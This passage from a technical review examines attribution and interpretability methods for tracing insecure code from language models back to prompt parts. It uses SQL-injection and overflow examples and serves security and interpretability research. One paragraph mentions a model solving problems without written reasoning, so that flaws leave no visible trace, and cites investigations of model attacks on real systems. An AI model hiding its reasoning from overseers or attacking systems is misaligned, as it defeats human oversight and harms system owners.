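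There are good reasons to doubt this. Steering towards correct code fixed 4.0% of the wrong programs and broke 14.7% of the correct ones, so more attention to the tests didn't reliably come with better code. Steering towards incorrect code was so strong that the model wrote strings of eights, and its attention in that state is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. The experiment also runs in the wrong direction for attribution, because it changes a feature and measures attention to the prompt. Deleting the test cases and measuring both the feature and the share of correct programs would be more direct.

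An attribution graph is better suited to following the prompt's influence. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, built one for each line of code that a version of Gemma-2 wrote. The method replaces each feed-forward block with a transcoder, which imitates the block using a small number of active features. It then holds the attention weights fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the prompt's tokens:

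contribution of i to j = (activity of i) × (strength of the connection from i to j)

Tracing these contributions back from the output gives paths that end at particular tokens. Suppose, in the running example, that a feature for "variable pasted into a query" adds 1.2 to the f-string's log-odds over the placeholder. If half the feature's input comes from the f-string in `find_order`, this path contributes 0.6. A separate path would run through `find_invoice`, so the graph could show two interchangeable causes that removing one function at a time would miss.

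He and colleagues used their graphs differently. They summarised each graph's shape in statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they connect. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the line was correct. Its AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. The best of the simpler measures they tried, such as the model's confidence, reached 0.51 to 0.59. A classifier trained on one language did much worse on another, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.62, so most of what it learned was specific to one language.

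They also repaired a bug in a binary search the model had written. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, but one line failed to shrink the range, so the program could loop forever. Using the graph, they identified a feature that they interpret as a "greedy matching" habit. When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. This makes it plausible that the feature contributed to the bug, but the paper describes only this case in detail and gives no success rate. It also doesn't trace the feature back to the words of the request, although the graph includes them.

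### What the graphs leave out

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes freezing attention as a standard part of the method. This matters for insecure code because attention carries information from an old function to a new one. A graph can show that the f-string in `find_order` contributed to the new query, but not why the model attended to that function instead of a secure one nearby. The transcoders also only approximate the feed-forward blocks, and whatever they miss appears in the graph as error nodes with no interpretation. Because a graph explains an output the model produced, it suits an unsafe-choice flaw better than a missing check.

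### Tracing a security flaw to the prompt

Nobody appears to have published a trace from prompt tokens, through a model's internal features, to a security flaw in the code it wrote. Wendlinger and colleagues leave the analysis of input features to future work.

The closest study, *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026), traced how Gemma-2-2b classified 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. It reports that certain attention heads respond to safe coding patterns, and that the model classifies a function as vulnerable when these heads stay inactive. Switching off 20 neurons in one layer halved the model's accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities. If the same heads also affect the code the model writes, they could help explain missing checks, but the study didn't test code generation.

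An experimenter could make the missing connection with activation patching, the technique that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. It would take three runs on the running example. The first uses the original prompt, where the margin is 2. The second uses a prompt with secure queries in `find_order` and `find_invoice`, where the margin might be −2. The third uses the original prompt again but copies in one head's output from the second run. The share of the effect that passes through that head is then

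[M(original) − M(original with copied head)] / [M(original) − M(repaired)]

If copying the head's output lowers the margin from 2 to 1, the share is 1/4. Unlike steering, this measures a change that the prompt itself caused. The shares of different heads don't have to add up to 100%, because one head can take over from another, as `find_invoice` does when `find_order` is missing. Yan and Yao mention copied values as a possible refinement of their knockouts.

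### The tools in late 2026

The software for such experiments is easy to get. The open-source program circuit-tracer computes attribution graphs, and the website Neuronpedia displays them for selected models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds a library for training transcoders and an interface for grouping and changing features. These tools all require a model with open weights.

Other tools translate hidden states into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. An experimenter could use it to check whether a concept such as "injection" appears just before the model opens the f-string. As with a probe, finding the concept wouldn't show that it affected the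 model's choice.

The largest research teams have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

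One of the Anthropic team's priorities is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including which "contextual factors" drove a model's decisions, which is close to prompt attribution. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason this work may increasingly require access to a model's internals. A flaw that once appeared in a written draft might now leave no trace before the final code. So far, the investigations Lindsey cites concern misconduct such as attacks on real systems, not ordinary flaws like an unsafe database query.

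## When token attribution gives a wrong diagnosis or none

An attribution method ranks the parts of a prompt for any output, even when no part of the prompt explains the flaw. A developer who edits the top-ranked part may then see no change, or may fix one program and find the same flaw in the next. These failures have different causes, and most leave a sign the developer can look for before trusting the scores.

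### The model writes the flaw out of habit

Suppose a model is choosing a hash function. The security margin of the unsafe choice is 4.0 when the prompt contains only the task, and 4.3 when it also contains two comments and an old function, so the Shapley values of those three parts sum to 0.3. If the old function's value is 0.2, a tool that rescales the scores to sum to 100% will give it 67% of the credit. But deleting all three parts lowers the probability of the unsafe choice only from 98.7% to 98.2%.

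The sign of a habit is a margin or vulnerability rate that stays high after the experimenter removes every suspect part of the prompt at once. Removing them one at a time isn't enough, because when causes are redundant, the remaining ones can keep the result high. Reporting the stripped prompt's margin next to the attribution scores helps, since the scores alone don't show how little there was to explain.

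Blain and Noiseux tested whether an instruction could overcome such habits. They gave 50 requests to five models, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that asked for security best practices and guards against integer overflow. In an integer overflow, a number too large for its storage wraps around to a small one. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. Mistral Large improved by 12 points and Llama 3.3 70B got 2 points worse. The instruction had no measurable effect on requests that involved memory allocation, even though it asked for guards against integer overflow, the usual flaw in those programs.

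Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned the pattern from public C code, which mostly lacks overflow checks. That is plausible, but the experiment is small. With 250 programs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a 4-point rise to a 12-point fall. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. On LSCBench, one sentence asking for secure code nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that were both working and secure. Sun and colleagues found that a similar sentence substantially improved web applications by all three agents they tried it on. Whether a prompt can override an insecure habit therefore depends on the model.

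*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording more systematically. It has 150 Python cryptography tasks, each in three versions. The insecure version suggests a plausible shortcut, such as turning off certificate checks. The neutral version asks for production-ready code, and the secure version spells out good practice. Seven models wrote five programs for each prompt, and GPT-4o judged them. The table gives the share of vulnerable programs for three of the models and for all seven together.

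| Wording | All seven models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 76.9% | 88.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% |
| Neutral | 74.2% | 90.2% | 68.8% | 73.6% |
| Secure | 71.7% | 88.2% | 64.0% | 73.7% |

These rates can hide an effect of wording on a particular flaw, because they count a program as vulnerable if it has any of 58 types of flaw. Manolov and colleagues report that secure wording often removed the flaw it named while others remained. If a program no longer encrypts with a fixed starting value but still contains a hardcoded key, it still counts as vulnerable. The results are therefore good evidence that asking for security doesn't make cryptographic code secure, but weak evidence that the prompt has no influence on a particular flaw. To test whether a model produces one flaw regardless of the prompt, an experimenter has to count that flaw separately.

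If an instruction that names the flaw doesn't remove it, the fix has to come from outside the prompt. The model can, for example, review its own code. In Blain and Noiseux's review test, the detection rate ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large, but every program was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. Sun and colleagues' agents found their own flaw in 69.9% of cases. Self-review therefore needs to be combined with an exploit test or analyser.

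### An earlier line of output settles the flaw

Suppose a developer asks for "a small database module with a minimal query helper, then a function that finds a user by name", and the model writes this:

```python
def run(db, sql):
    return db.execute(sql).fetchall()

def find_user(db, name):
    return run(db, f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")
```

The injection is in the last line, but the trouble starts in the first. The helper accepts only a finished string, so `find_user` can't use it to pass the name separately. Say the model writes the injection 95% of the time after this helper, and 12% of the time after a helper that also accepts values. Say also that the word "minimal" raises the probability of the string-only helper from 27% to 73%. With h standing for the helper and x for the prompt,

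P(flaw | x) = Σ P(h | x) × P(flaw | x, h)

where the sum runs over both helpers. The flaw's probability is 73% with the word "minimal" and 34% without it. But if the experimenter keeps the helper fixed and attributes only the last line, "minimal" gets a score of about zero.

This failure shows up as low scores throughout the prompt and a high score for something the model wrote itself. Restarting generation from different points can confirm it. In this example, 95% of programs have the flaw when generation restarts after the helper, compared with 73% when it restarts before the helper.

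The remedy is to attribute in two stages:

1. Treat the functions or lines the model has already written as parts, alongside the parts of the prompt, and find which of them affects the flaw. Replacing a part works better than deleting it, because without `run` the program would call a function that doesn't exist.
2. Make the part found in stage 1 the new target. Here the experimenter would compare `def run(db, sql):` with `def run(db, sql, values=()):` and attribute the margin between them to the prompt.

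An edit test then has to regenerate the whole program, including the helper. If a reasoning model drafted the helper before answering, the second stage should target the draft.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, automate much of this. Their method, AttriCoT, divides both the prompt and the output into units, removes each unit in turn, and fits

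log P(yₜ | everything before it) ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜ [xₛ present] + Σ βᵣₜ [yᵣ present]

where each bracket is 1 or 0. The α weights measure the influence of prompt units on output unit yₜ, and the β weights measure the influence of earlier output. (In practice they average the log-probability over the unit's tokens.) Ten prompt units and 40 output units take about 50 runs, which give the weights for every pair. A developer could follow a large β from the flaw to the helper, and then a large α from the helper to the word "minimal".

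Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using questions in mathematics, science and logic. Its scores predicted the effect of removing units better than the alternatives. It hasn't been tried on insecure code, and it needs the model's log-probabilities. Removing one unit at a time also misses redundant causes. A variant that also removes random pairs should catch some of them, but it takes twice the computation.

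Long reasoning makes the problem worse because older attribution tools tend to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input, according to Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They found that tracing attribution back even one step through the reasoning made the scores more faithful. For models that handle both images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up the attribution along every path from an input token to the answer, including paths through the reasoning.

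Another approach scores the reasoning and the answer together. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chosen prompt tokens with a neutral marker, measures how far the log-probability of the whole response falls, and divides that change among the tokens. A token's score is positive if it made the response more likely and negative if it made it less likely. In the example, "minimal" would get credit for its effect on the helper, because the helper is part of the response. On Qwen3-8B, the method had the best results in deletion tests on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. To trace a flaw, it would make sense to score only the helper and the vulnerable line, because the many harmless tokens in the full response would dilute the result.

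When the model is an agent, the text that led to an output may be many steps before it. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full insurance refund. Ordinary attribution traces the promise to the message just before it, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The real sources include the health reason the customer gave several messages earlier. Tokengeist attributes the promise to earlier messages, then attributes those messages in turn, until it reaches something the user or the system prompt supplied.

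Tang and colleagues' method raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on one set of conversations. Most of the gain comes from the repeated tracing, since even a simple measure of text similarity improved from 39.8% to 76.5% when they applied it step by step. But the conversations concern bookings and shopping, not code, and language models wrote the answer key, with people checking part of it. The results show that the method finds where information came from, but not that it finds what caused the model to write code one way rather than another.

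### The danger depends on another part of the program

SQL doesn't allow a placeholder for the name of a table, so programmers often write functions like this:

```python
def list_rows(db, table):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {table}").fetchall()
```

`list_rows` is harmless if the code that calls it accepts only "orders" and "invoices", but the program is open to injection if that code passes on whatever a visitor typed. If the model writes the calling code after the function, the attribution scores for its f-string are the same in the safe and unsafe programs, because they depend only on the text before the f-string.

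Memory allocation has the same problem. The C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` reserves four bytes for each of n numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, an n of 1,073,741,825 requires 4,294,967,300 bytes, which wraps around to 4, so the program reserves only 4 bytes and then writes far beyond them. The same expression is safe if earlier code limits n to 1,000. Blain and Noiseux's analyser lets n take any value when it checks for overflow, so it could flag the expression even when other code makes it safe. These possible false alarms are another reason for caution about their vulnerability rates.

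Whether a flaw can be exploited can even depend on the version of Python. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven flaws they had selected, and six of the attacks worked. The seventh targeted an archive-unpacking function that GPT-4o had written, and Python 3.12 stopped the attack with an error.

Patir and colleagues found that some programs appeared to follow the relevant security rule but remained exploitable, for example because the rule was too general to determine what a particular operation needed. Other programs blocked the attack by a method the rule didn't mention. An attribution that compares a rule-following line with a rule-breaking one would misdescribe both kinds of program.

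A developer can recognise this failure when changing code outside the vulnerable span makes the exploit succeed or fail. The best remedy is to trace the data before attributing anything. An analyser such as CodeQL can list the steps from the visitor's input to the database call. The experimenter can then attribute each choice along that path, including the choice to leave out a check on the table name. If the path is unclear, the experimenter can replace the security margin with an exploit test over repeated samples, as with missing-check flaws.

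Data flow can also spoil an edit test. If an experimenter repairs a neighbouring function and the exploit stops working, the model may have written better code, or the repair may have blocked the attack by itself. Sun and colleagues ruled out the second explanation in their C and C++ projects. They confirmed that the exploit worked in both the secure and the insecure version of each project with the original flawed code, and failed in both with the official fix. Anyone who edits code that might call the new function, or be called by it, needs the same check.

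### High scores on irrelevant text

*The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, compared attribution scores with the known location of flaws. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, had to detect vulnerabilities rather than write code. Its prompt contained similar functions labelled as vulnerable or safe, followed by the function to classify. Hannan scored every token using integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and took the 50 highest. For most of the data, tokens counted as vulnerable if a later security fix had changed them.

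About 40% to 52% of the top 50 tokens lay in the example functions, and fewer than 2% were vulnerable tokens. Hannan concludes that the model's correct answers don't always rest on the vulnerable code. But both figures need to be compared with the share of the prompt that each kind of text takes up. The next table makes this comparison for the vulnerable functions that the model identified correctly, using prompt shares calculated from the average token counts in the thesis.

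| Dataset | Examples, share of prompt | Examples, share of top 50 | Vulnerable tokens, share of prompt | Vulnerable tokens, share of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVul, Python | 77% | 48% | 1.02% | 0.88% |
| SVEN, Python | 75% | 48% | 1.04% | 0.46% |
| PyVul, JavaScript and TypeScript | 82% | 53% | 1.42% | 0.55% |
| NodeMedic | 71% | 44% | 2.32% | 1.23% |

The examples take up most of the prompt, so a random selection would include more of them than the top 50 does. It would also include slightly more of the vulnerable tokens on all four datasets.

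This could mean that integrated gradients failed, but the model may also have often answered correctly without recognising the flaw, in which case an accurate explanation would not point to the flaw either. The model's accuracy on the PyVul Python functions was 61.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. The thesis has no test that separates these two possibilities, such as deleting the top 50 tokens and checking whether the answer changes more than it does after deleting 50 random ones.

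The numbers don't apply to generation, where an example function may well be the real cause of a flaw, but the method for reading them still works. Before trusting a list of top tokens, an experimenter can divide each region's share of the list by its share of the prompt. A ratio near 1 means the region's tokens appear in the list about as often as chance would predict. A region with a high ratio is worth testing by deletion, even if its text looks irrelevant to a programmer, since people often misjudge what influenced a model.

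### What the impossibility results rule out

Some failures would remain even with perfect calculations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that usually count as strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

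It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard way to estimate Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose someone wants to use a score to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near x, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any such rule,

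specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often the rule reports no behaviour when it is absent. Both are worst-case rates over all models that fit the description. A biased coin that lands on "yes" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

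An example with one input shows why. As the input goes from a baseline of 0 to its real value of 1, one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another model's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1. Completeness requires the input to have a score of 1 in both models, yet a small further increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the real input, so it doesn't show how the output responds to small changes near the real input.

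The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around x, that the baseline reaches outside the region of interest, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks easily meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores are exactly right. The theorem doesn't prove that scores are usually wrong, but in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost every task. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

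The theorem doesn't apply directly to the running example, because a part of a prompt is either present or absent, but a similar problem arises there. `find_order`, `find_invoice` and the one-liner comment each have a Shapley value of 1. They would have the same values in another model whose margin starts at −1 and rises by 1 for each part present. Deleting `find_order` would lower that model's margin by 1 but leave the original model's margin unchanged, so nobody could predict the effect of the deletion from the Shapley values.

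Direct edit tests escape because they don't infer the model's behaviour from a summary. They run the model on the changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n evaluations at random points near x can detect whether the output responds to an input with perfect specificity and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change that matters, δ is the size of the region, and L limits how steeply the output can change. If 2ε / Lδ is 0.1, 22 evaluations give a sensitivity of 90%. The cost grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For ten inputs, their example takes about 20,000 evaluations.

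Language models have no useful limit on how much a small prompt edit can change their output. Single-character edits, for example, flipped secure code to insecure. A developer therefore can't test a few rewordings and assume the rest will behave alike. But the developer can still test one planned edit by running the model with and without it, though sampling noise may account for some of the difference.

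*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in the proof-checking language Lean, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" has a different meaning here than in Bilodeau and colleagues' work. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rank the same inputs differently. The result matters most when someone explains one model and applies the explanation to another, such as a fine-tuned copy or the next release.

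### The models studied and the models in use

Most attribution research uses models much smaller than those that now write production code. The table lists work that explains insecure code or could help explain it.

| Work | Models | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Danas's thesis | a GPT-2 model | Python with known flaws |
| Yan and Yao | two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | internal components and insecure Python |
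| Cicalese and colleagues | three open models, 14.7 to 72 billion parameters | phrases deleted from short requests |
| Wei and colleagues | four reasoning models, 8 to 14 billion parameters | reasoning about mathematics, science and logic |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B | retrieval and reasoning |
| Sun and colleagues | five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | secure and insecure code in whole repositories |

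Only Sun and colleagues tested frontier systems, and they did so by editing the repository, not by scoring tokens. Their results show that the prompt still strongly influences the strongest models. They don't show whether patterns found by scoring tokens in small models, such as the role of late sentences or of certain syntax categories, also hold for an agent that reasons at length and reads dozens of files.

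When a closed model's token probabilities are hidden, attribution can be run on its transcript with a small open model, as Tang and colleagues did. In their main test, the conversations came from GPT-4.1 and the attribution from models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Repeated tracing helped about as much as it did when a model explained its own output. This is encouraging for finding where a piece of information entered a conversation, but the method is riskier for tracing a security flaw, because the small model's margin between an f-string and a placeholder reflects its own tendencies. A small model that copies every nearby example would give `find_order` a high score even if that example had not influenced the closed model.

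Agents also choose much of their own prompt. Deleting a file from a finished transcript shows how much it affected the last step. If a developer instead deletes the file from the repository and reruns the agent, the agent may open a different file, which could contain the same mistake. The second test gives information closer to what the developer needs, but it takes a full run each time.

Detecting the largest effects takes a manageable number of runs. By the usual sample-size formula, about 11 runs of each version are enough for an effect as large as that of insecure code on GPT-5.6 Sol in the C and C++ projects. When the agent is closed, an open model or the agent's own explanation can help narrow down which of the opened files to repair first. Smaller effects would take hundreds of runs to detect, and there is no good substitute for those runs yet.

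In a system with several agents, another agent may have written the insecure function in the prompt. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) deals with agents that revise programs and adopt functions from one another without recording where they came from. The task is to trace a function that fails a safety test to the agent and version that introduced the problem, using the agents' saved versions, timestamps and behaviour on fixed inputs. Prompt attribution would find the copy that the last agent read, but repairing only that copy would leave the original for other agents to adopt.
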